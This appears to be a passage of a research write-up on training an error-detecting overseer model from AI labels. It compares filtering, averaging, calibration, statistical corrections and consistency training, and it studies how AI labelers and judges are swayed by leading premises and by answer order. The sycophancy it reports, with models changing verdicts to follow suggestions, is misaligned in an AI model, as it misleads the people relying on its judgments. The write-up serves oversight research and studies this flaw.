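The *Brier skill score* expresses such an improvement as a share of the Brier score from always forecasting the average. It is 0 for confidence scores that do no better than the average and 1 for perfect ones. For the 1,000 answers, forecasting a 20% chance of an error every time gives a Brier score of 0.160. Using the measured probabilities for the two neutral verdicts lowers it to 0.110, a skill score of 31%, and using those for the three answer patterns lowers it to 0.095, a skill score of 41%. In this example, the pair of leading questions gives more information than the neutral question, provided that the developer keeps the failed pairs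 and their probability.

### Finer scores from the same two prompts

An answer pattern ignores how close each verdict was. If the labeler's probabilities are available, the developer can calculate the log-odds of "error" under each premise. Call them a, with the premise that there is an error, and b, with the premise that there is none. Two scores follow:

Average = (a + b) / 2

Gap = a − b

In the margin model, a = m + d and b = m − d, so the average of a and b is the margin m, and the gap between them is twice the push d. Suppose the labeler gives "error" a probability of 91% with the first premise and 34% with the second. The log-odds are 2.31 and −0.66, so the average is 0.83, which corresponds to 70%. Another item with probabilities of 72% and 68% also averages about 70%, but it passes the check because its gap is only 0.19, while the first item fails with a gap of 2.98.

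*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for treating a premise as a fixed shift in log-odds. Three small reasoning models answered each multiple-choice question hundreds of times, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)." In other versions, the hint came from the user's friend or dog. The average shift in log-odds was about the same whether a model had chosen the suggested answer 10% or 90% of the time without the hint.

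But the shift varied widely from item to item and depended on which answer the hint suggested. Two premises that shift the answer by equal amounts on average may therefore shift it by unequal amounts on a particular item, and the average of a and b will then differ from the margin.

The items that moved most with the friend's hint also tended to move most with the dog's, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. This suggests that the gap measures a fairly stable property of the item and isn't just a quirk of one wording. An item can be easy to sway and still have the right label, though, so the developer has to find out whether the gap helps. One way is to fit this formula to gold labels:

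ln[P / (1 − P)] = α + β × |average| + γ × gap

P is the probability that the verdict favored by the average is right. The method extends *Platt scaling*, which converts a single score into a probability and often needs fewer than 100 gold labels. The developer should leave out the gap if including it doesn't lower the Brier score on fresh items.

Some models don't provide their probabilities, and a model that reasons first may reach its verdict before it writes the answer word. In either case, the developer can ask each question many times and count the answers. If k of n answers are "error", Guo and colleagues use ln[(k + ½) / (n − k + ½)], which stays finite even when every answer is the same. Ten "error" answers out of ten give 3.04. This takes far more than two calls per item, so it may only be practical for a sample of items.

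### Asking the labeler how sure it is

Asking the labeler for its confidence would take less compute, but a leading premise can change that confidence too. In *PARROT* (Çelebi et al.), when an expert endorsed a wrong option, GPT-4's confidence in the right option fell by 0.51 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale, and its confidence in the expert's option rose by 0.69. High confidence from GPT-4 under one premise would therefore mostly reflect the premise. GPT-4.1's confidence changed far less.

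*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) tested how users' suggestions affect confidence estimates when models answer factual and logical questions and when they predict the outcomes of unfinished conversations, such as whether a negotiation will end in a deal. When all the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell by 21 to 45 points on the conversations and by 7 to 20 points on the questions.

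Surprisingly, the Brier scores of the confidence estimates usually improved or stayed about the same. This is only partly reassuring, because Sicilia and colleagues refitted the calibration for each mix of right and wrong suggestions, and it is easy to forecast the accuracy of a model that is nearly always wrong. The skill score allows for this, and on the questions it was only 2% to 6% with ordinary Platt scaling. It rose to between 5% and 13% when they fitted separate adjustments for prompts with no suggestion, a suggestion with no stated confidence, a hesitant suggestion and a confident one.

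In an opposite-framed pair, one premise is true and the other is false, no matter how confidently each is stated. In the study's closest condition, users were right half the time regardless of how confident they sounded. No method had a skill score above 1% on the conversations in that condition. Those conversations were hard to predict in any case, but confidence from a single leading prompt looks like a weak guide. Combining both framings or using the neutral prompt is safer.

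A follow-up question such as "How confident are you in that verdict?" requires the model to judge its own answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were better calibrated about an answer when it came from the user than when it was their own. A developer could instead present the verdict in a fresh context as someone else's, although this may bias the model in another way.

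Asking a model for a confidence score can also change its verdict. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 while someone tried to talk them out of their answers. The models became easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Adding this request to the leading prompts could change which items pass, so it belongs in a separate prompt.

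Good calibration doesn't show that a labeler resists suggestion. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when a model was trained to be sycophantic, its expected calibration error rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance.

### Correcting the total for known mistakes

Someone who only wants to know how many answers contain errors can correct the total without knowing which labels are wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the Singapore project on feedback for student programs, which show why a correction may be necessary. Most of the project's 14 judge models caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, and more than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14.

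Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that recognises 96% of the valid items and 25% of the invalid ones is still right about 91% of the time.

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each AI system's feedback was valid. Letting any four of the 14 judges veto an item reduced the largest error to 2.8 percentage points. They then fitted a regression that estimated each judge's two accuracy rates together with the quality of each system. Without human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. With full human labels for one system, the error matched the veto's, and with labels for five it fell to 1.2 points. Labeling those five systems' feedback took roughly 5,000 human judgments, but a developer can then use the method on new systems without labeling their feedback.

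The regression rests on a simple relationship that also works for a single labeler. *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty answers that the labeler calls faulty, and *specificity* is the share of correct answers that it calls correct. The observed share of "error" labels combines true alarms and false ones:

Observed = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

*Prevalence* is the true share of faulty answers. Solving for it gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

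Prevalence = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Under the neutral prompt, the labeler in the worked example calls 21.5% of the answers faulty. Its sensitivity is 67.5% (135 of 200) and its specificity is 90% (720 of 800). The correction gives 0.115 / 0.575 = 20%, the true share of faulty answers.

After filtering, 16.5% of the kept answers have the label "error". Sensitivity among the kept answers is 76.9% and specificity is 94.4%, so the correction estimates that 15.3% of them are faulty. This estimate is right for the kept answers but too low for the full batch, because the filter discards faulty answers more often than correct ones. Applying the neutral prompt's sensitivity and specificity to the kept labels gives 11.3%, which is wrong for both the kept answers and the full batch.

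The correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. For a judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, the denominator is 0.21, so a 2-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of nearly 10 points in the corrected rate.

Even with a better labeler, the correction may not save any human work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the developer in the example measured these on 200 faulty and 200 correct answers, then applied the correction to a very large batch. The margin of error would be about 6.2 points. If people instead labeled 400 random answers from the batch and ignored the labeler, the margin would be 3.9 points.

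Lee and colleagues found the same with real data. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons. The correction is more attractive when the gold set already exists and the developer can use it for many batches.

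### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* uses human labels more efficiently. It starts with the AI's average over a large batch and adds the average difference between human and AI labels in a random sample. The audit in the previous section worked this way when it corrected 215 "error" labels to 200 errors. A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the AI labels get:

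Estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (AI average in the batch − AI average in the sample)

Setting λ = 0 gives the AI labels no effect, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed λ the estimate is right on average even if the AI labels are biased. Accurate AI labels make it more precise.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb for the saving. When the AI-labeled batch is large, the number of human labels needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in the human labels that the AI labels explain. For the neutral verdicts in the worked example, R² is 0.31, so about 275 human labels would do the work of 400. If the developer uses the measured probability for each answer pattern as the prediction, R² is 0.41 and about 237 labels are enough.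 (These are the skill scores from earlier, because each probability is the actual share of errors in its group.)

Theory also supports using the patterns this way. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that the most precise estimate replaces each AI label with the share of items with that label that humans labeled positive. They also proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the human labels are a random sample of the same data.

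That condition matters. Suppose a developer reuses a pilot set in which half the answers contain errors. The labeler would call 38.75% of them faulty and people would call 50% faulty, a difference of 11.25 points. Adding this to the observed 21.5% gives 32.75%, far above the true 20%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 20% if the labeler's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it mainly for this reason.

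Prediction-powered inference can use a filter without biasing the total. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) use predictions only from regions of the data where they are informative. They apply the same filter to the AI labels in the batch and in the human-labeled sample, and they keep all the human labels. A developer could likewise ignore the AI labels on failed pairs while people still label some of those items. The usual two-question filter removes the items themselves, which is why its total is 15.3%.

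Small samples of human labels limit the benefit of PPI++. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that PPI++ beats human labels alone only if AI and human labels are correlated strongly enough, and that the required correlation depends on the number of human labels.

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) develops an approach that directs human labels to the items where the AI is least sure. For estimating an average, however, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports a 2026 proof that choosing items by uncertainty is no better in the long run than sampling at a fixed rate. A developer who only wants the overall error rate can therefore use fixed-rate sampling, which is simpler.

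### When to calibrate again

The probability attached to an answer pattern depends on how common errors are. Suppose the labeler behaves as before, but only 5% of the next 1,000 answers contain an error. It will call about 25 faulty answers and 47.5 correct ones "error" under both premises. The accuracy of a passing "error" label falls from 71% to 34%, while a passing "no error" label becomes 99% accurate. If only the prevalence has changed, the developer can recalculate these figures from the old gold labels. If anything else has changed, the developer needs gold labels for the new batch.

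Calibration can also fail when the labeler starts judging a different AI system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen fraction to compare how well judges assessed answers from two models. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler used one model's calibration for both, one comparison favored the weaker model with high confidence. Jain and colleagues' regression assumes that a judge is equally accurate for every system. That assumption worked for their feedback data but evidently does not always hold. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each system before sharing gold labels between them.

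Recalibration is also needed when the labeler, the prompt or the pair of premises changes. Companies sometimes update a model without announcing it, so a developer who sees more failed pairs may not know whether the labeler or the incoming answers have changed. Li proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed *anchor set* of human-labeled items. Because the items and their human labels never change, a lasting shift in the gap between judge and human scores must come from the judge.

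If the developer checks the gap with an ordinary statistical test after every new score, the test will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated often enough. In Li's experiments, this happened in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li's method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, starting with a stake of 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the winnings are unlikely ever to grow large, so the developer can watch them continuously and react when they pass a set level.

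The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system under test. After a change to a stricter scoring prompt, it identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. For a two-question check, the developer could run both leading prompts on the anchor items and track the share of items with each answer pattern and the accuracy within each pattern. But an anchor set can't detect a change in the incoming answers, so the developer still needs people to label a regular random sample of them.

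## Comparing the filter with averaging, re-asking and human review

When an item's two answers conflict, discarding it is the cheapest option. In the worked example, the labeler followed the premise on 150 of 1,000 answers. The developer has already paid for 2,000 model calls by the time these conflicts appear, and spending a little more money or human time might save some of those 150 items.

### What to do with a conflicting item

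The table shows what each option requires beyond the check itself. Every option except discarding also requires some gold labels to test whether the condition in the last column holds.

| Option for the 150 items | Extra model calls | Human labeling | When it beats discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | None | None | |
| Average the two answers | None | None | The average favors the right verdict more often than not |
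| Use the neutral answer at a lower weight | 150 | None | The neutral answer is right more often than not |
| Ask a different model | 150 | None | The other model is accurate on these particular items |
| Send them to a person | None | 150 labels | People judge them reliably, and the items are worth the price |
| Correct the labels | Two training runs per round, plus one call per item | One comparison per proposed change | The reviewer is right more often than the existing labels |

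Averaging requires the labeler's probabilities, because a Yes and a No alone would tie. It also requires the two opposing premises to shift the labeler's answer by equal amounts. Asking the neutral prompt takes one more call per item but works even when the shifts are unequal.

Either way, these labels are weak. Suppose gold labels show that the neutral verdict is right on 60% of the conflicting items. Adding all 150 as ordinary labels would lower the accuracy of the training set from 91.8% to 87%. The developer can instead train the overseer toward a probability. For an item with the neutral verdict "error", the loss to minimize is

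−[0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q)]

where q is the probability of an error that the overseer gives. This loss is lowest at q = 0.6, so the overseer learns that the answer is doubtful. If the neutral verdict is right only half the time, the target becomes 0.5 and the item carries no verdict at all.

A different model is most useful when it is stronger and more expensive. If it costs ten times as much per call, using it for all 1,000 answers costs as much as 10,000 cheap calls. Running the two-question check first and sending only the 150 conflicts to the stronger model costs as much as 3,500 cheap calls. Models often share mistakes, but this matters less for the conflicts than for labels that pass the check, because the first model's answers to the conflicting items were inconsistent.

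A developer with several models can also pool their answers. *DIAL* (2026) combines the judgments of five AI judges with 60 to 300 human labels. It estimates how strongly each judge favors an answer because of its position, so it can keep items where position affects the judgment. Its results stayed stable when the researchers added judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content.

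Human review costs the most. Banerjee and colleagues estimated a cost of $1.30 per label for preference pairs, so reviewing the 150 items would cost $195. If people judged 90% of them correctly, 91.5% of the 1,000 labels would be right. That is about as accurate as the filter, but the developer would keep all 1,000 items, including the 70 faulty answers that the filter discards.

None of these options affects the 70 wrong labels that passed the check. Only a method that also reviews passing labels can find those.

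### Showing two answers in both orders

The closest established practice is meant to offset a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of its position. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that GPT-4 consistently gave higher scores to the first answer, even when the prompt told it to ignore the order. It proposed scoring each answer in both positions and averaging the scores. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of training on AI preferences, also asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the two results into one preference.

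Suppose a labeler prefers answer A with 80% probability when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. Averaging gives 60%, a weak preference for A. A rule that keeps only matching verdicts would discard the pair.

Swapping the order of the options has an advantage over using leading premises. The same bias toward one position pushes the answer in opposite directions in the two versions, so the pushes should be about equal in strength without careful wording.

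Answer order can have a very large effect on verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A filter would have discarded all those pairs. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that AI labels agreed with human labels 63.0% of the time when the answer people preferred came first, and 69.3% when it came second.

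*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It corrects an earlier version that reported 94.9% accuracy for a trained evaluator. The test had always put the preferred reply first, and the evaluator chose whichever reply came first on 75.8% of pairs.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested averaging in *SCOPE*, using four open models and three sets of human preferences, leaving out ties. Averaging over both orders made the labels 0.1 to 5.0 percentage points more accurate than asking once in a random order. Ten of the 12 gains were 1.5 points or less, which is modest for twice as many calls.

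Their other comparison, which bears more directly on the filter, tested how well two measures of confidence predicted which verdicts were right. One was whether the verdicts in the two orders agreed, and the other was the averaged probability. The averaged probability did better in all 12 cases. For Qwen2.5-14B on one set, the averaged probability had an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.679 for agreement. A pass-or-fail rule therefore discards information that the same two calls provide. Badshah and colleagues didn't train anything on the labels, so their results don't show how much this matters for an overseer.

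Averaging helps most when the labeler is inconsistent. In *LCES* (2025), which scored essays by comparing them in pairs, Mistral-7B changed its verdict on 51.4% of the comparisons in one set when the order of the essays changed. Correcting for order raised its agreement with human scores from 0.510 to 0.536 (1 is perfect agreement). For GPT-4o-mini, agreement fell slightly, from 0.664 to 0.658. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the options in a scoring rubric changed the top-ranked candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. But it warns that removing this bias doesn't necessarily bring scores closer to human ones, because other biases remain.

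Asking once and randomizing the order takes less compute. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) does this when collecting training signals. Randomizing prevents order bias from favoring one side across the whole dataset, but the bias can still make individual labels wrong. In the same paper, reversing the order changed one reward model's score on a test by 46.2 points.

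In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked six models to compare texts that people had already ranked. On a set of school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the human ranking, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. An order filter would therefore remove a larger share of the closest pairs here. Many of the model's conflicting verdicts were reasonable, since the texts were nearly equal.

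Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet the rankings computed from their verdicts were almost equally close to the human ranking, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. A developer who chose between the two models by consistency would have rejected Gemma for almost no gain in agreement with the human ranking.

The case for averaging is stronger when the goal is a ranking, because each text appears in many comparisons and errors on close pairs largely cancel. No other comparisons offset an error in a standalone label such as "this answer contains an error", so there is more reason to discard doubtful labels of that kind.

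### What happens when models train on the labels

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained small text classifiers on labels from Qwen2.5-7B and tried two ways of repairing the labels. In one, they ranked the labels by *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the labeler's probability is spread over the possible answers, and replaced the most uncertain 5% or 25% with gold labels. They call this filtering, although it doesn't discard any items.

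The other method was a *consistency ensemble*. They labeled each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and replaced the label with a human one if the labeler's answer changed. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting classifiers:

| Task | AI labels only | Uncertain labels replaced | Changing labels replaced | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
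| Product categories | 92.7% | 91.8% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| Political manifestos | 71.5% | 71.1% | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| Offensive tweets | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

Replacing the most uncertain labels with correct ones hardly helped, but replacing the labels that changed when the prompt did closed between 57% and 84% of the accuracy gap. This suggests that changing the prompt can reveal harmful labels that the labeler's own probabilities don't, which is encouraging for the two-question check. But some of the advantage may come from the number of human labels, because the entropy method replaced a fixed share of labels, while the ensemble replaced every label that changed.

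The result also supports sending conflicts to people more than discarding them. Repeated labeling is expensive. Lu and Smith point out that labeling 5% of a collection five times takes as many calls as labeling 25% of it once.

In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) used GPT-4 models to label messages for distorted patterns of thinking, such as treating one failure as proof of permanent failure. They ran each prompt five times, kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs, and discarded messages without a stable label. This removed between 6% and 25% of the 2,530 messages, depending on the model and its settings.

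Classifiers trained on the stable labels appeared to do much better than those trained on human labels. In one comparison, their F1 score for identifying the main distortion was 0.559, against 0.384. (F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels that are found.) But Sharma and colleagues tested each classifier against labels from the same source as its training labels, and consistent labels are easier to learn whether or not they are correct. The researchers also removed the unstable messages from the test set.

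An expert review didn't settle the matter. Three experts read 101 messages on which the human and AI labels differed, and they split almost evenly between the two. They agreed with one another only a little better than chance. This study mainly shows that the four-in-five rule produces labels that are easy to learn, though the labels may well be good too.

### Correcting labels instead of removing them

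Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied a way to improve training data when both the data and the reviewers are unreliable. Their data were written answers to requests, and each round of the method has five steps:

1. Split the dataset in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't simply repeat mistakes it has memorized.
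3. Ask the reviewer to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer if the reviewer prefers the new one, changing at most 15% of the dataset and starting with the choices the reviewer is surest about.
5. Train a fresh model on the revised data, then repeat.

Ye and colleagues tested this on math problems, database code and general instructions. A small model wrote the original answers and acted as the reviewer. The trained models improved over several rounds, while training with DPO on the same kind of unreliable comparisons brought little or no improvement. The method still needed the comparisons, because replacing answers without any review made the results worse.

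They also tried the method on general instructions with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each answer and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. It again did better than DPO. The 1,000 comparisons in a round would take between 8 and 17 hours, which is much less work than writing new answers but still a substantial amount.

A developer could adapt the method to yes-or-no labels by training a classifier on each half of the data and reviewing only the labels that the other half's classifier contradicts. Ye and colleagues say the data will improve as long as the reviewer picks the better answer more than half the time. Yes-or-no labels may need a better reviewer, because if 70% of the disputed labels are already right, a reviewer who is right 60% of the time will make them worse.

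Unlike the two-question check, this method can correct labels that stay the same under both premises. But it probably won't find a mistake that the labeler makes every time. If the labeler missed every misleading omission, both classifiers would learn to miss them too, and neither would propose a change.

### Changing the labeler

Another approach is to make the labeler less suggestible. In *consistency training*, the developer records a model's answer to a question with no leading remark, then trains the model to give the same answer when a leading remark is added.

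Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. One trains the model to produce the same words, and the other trains it to have similar internal activity. Both reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models, and the version that matches words did so without a loss of general knowledge. They acknowledge that the method assumes the model already behaves well on the plain question.

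That assumption is a problem for a labeler. If consistency training worked perfectly in the worked example, the labeler would give its neutral verdict to all 1,000 answers under both premises. Every label would pass the check, but only 855 would be right. The 75 wrong verdicts among the swayed items would become stubborn errors, and the check could no longer find them. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) also cites evidence that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

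*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models. All four made the models less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence. Part of the reason is that Gemma-2-2B's own answer was different on 144 of the 239 training questions where the user suggested the right answer. On those questions, the most direct of the four methods trained the model to reject a correct suggestion.

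If a model is used only for labeling, ignoring correct suggestions does little harm, because the premises in the check's questions are never evidence. Ignoring them matters more if the same model will later read reports from people who may have noticed a real error.

The training's effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Gupta and colleagues put it before the question during training. When they tested the models with the suggestion at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. In the Eiffel Tower prompts, the premise comes after the item, so a labeler trained this way might still be easy to sway. Varying the suggestion's position during training made one of the methods work at the end of the prompt too, but halved its effect at the start in one of the two models.

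Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tried to teach a model which outside guidance to trust. The guidance came as *rubrics*, lists of questions to consider when comparing two answers. They started with 5,000 pairs of answers with known preferences and had a model write 16 rubrics for each pair. A rubric counted as helpful if it moved the model's judgment toward the known preference and left the model favoring the preferred answer, and as misleading if it did the opposite.

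They then trained one model to write helpful rubrics and another to check whether a rubric was helpful before using it. If the second model classifies a rubric as misleading, it judges the answers again without it. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges prefer style over substance, a Qwen3-8B judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics scored 81.3%, and this method raised accuracy to 87.8%. With Tulu3-8B, accuracy rose only from 64.9% to 65.6%.

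The misleading rubrics were the most useful part of the training data. Removing them lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three tests from 83.5% to 80.7%. This suggests a developer could use leading premises to train a labeler as well as to test it, though a bare opinion gives the labeler much less to evaluate than a rubric does.

C2 still needs thousands of preferences known to be correct, which the developer may not have. Weaker models also sometimes reject useful rubrics, and C2 uses about 2.5 times as much text per judgment. To test whether the extra computing explained the gains, Kawabata and Sugawara let the ordinary judge vote 2.5 times as often on another test. C2 still scored about two points higher, or slightly more. A trial of the two-question check needs the same kind of control for extra computing.

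### A fair trial of the filter

A trial could start with 10,000 answers and give each method up to two calls per answer. Five sets of labels would separate the possible explanations for any improvement:

| Method | Calls per answer | Labels used for training |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral prompt | 1 | All |
| Two neutral prompts | 2 | All except the least certain, removing as many as the filter does |
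| Averaging | 2 | All, using the average of the two leading prompts |
| The filter | 2 | Those with the same verdict under both premises |
| Random removal | 2 | The averaged labels, removing as many as the filter does at random |

The single neutral prompt uses only half the budget, so the trial should also include a version that uses the other half to label 10,000 more answers. Random removal should use the averaged labels because their verdicts match the filter's on every item that passes. The two methods then differ only in which items they remove.

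People should label random samples of the kept and discarded items, as described in *Turning the answers into calibrated confidence*. These samples would show how accurate each set of labels is, and how often the neutral and averaged verdicts are right on the discarded items.

Next, the researchers would train the same overseer on each set. They should repeat the training at least five times, because AI labels can make the results unstable. When Lu and Smith trained five classifiers on AI labels for political manifestos, all five gave the same label to only 30% of the test items, compared with 82% for classifiers trained on human labels. The overseers should also get the same number of training steps, so that a smaller dataset doesn't mean less training.

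The test set must be separate, have gold labels and include every kind of case, regardless of how the labeler responds to it. If exactly one of two overseers is right on about 10% of the cases, around 960 cases will measure the difference in their accuracy to within 2 percentage points. The researchers should report missed errors and false alarms separately. They should also run the leading prompts on the test cases and keep every case, so that they can compare the overseers on those where the labeler's verdict changes.

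The researchers should also preregister their predictions and main measure. When Gupta and colleagues wrote down predictions for 27 outcomes, only 14 turned out as they expected.

To favor the filter, the overseer trained on its labels would have to outperform the others on the full test set, even if those labels were more accurate. If the filter beat random removal but not averaging, it would be identifying weak labels, but discarding them would waste useful information. If it only matched re-asking with two neutral prompts, the leading premises would reveal nothing beyond the labeler's ordinary uncertainty. If its overseer raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors, the filter would suit only a developer who mainly wants to avoid false alarms.

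Checking the neutral verdicts on the discarded items against the gold labels would help explain the result. If only about half of those verdicts are right, the filter loses little by dropping them, though people could still label the items. If 70% are right, training on probabilities would probably be better. The researchers should then repeat the trial with another labeler and another kind of error.
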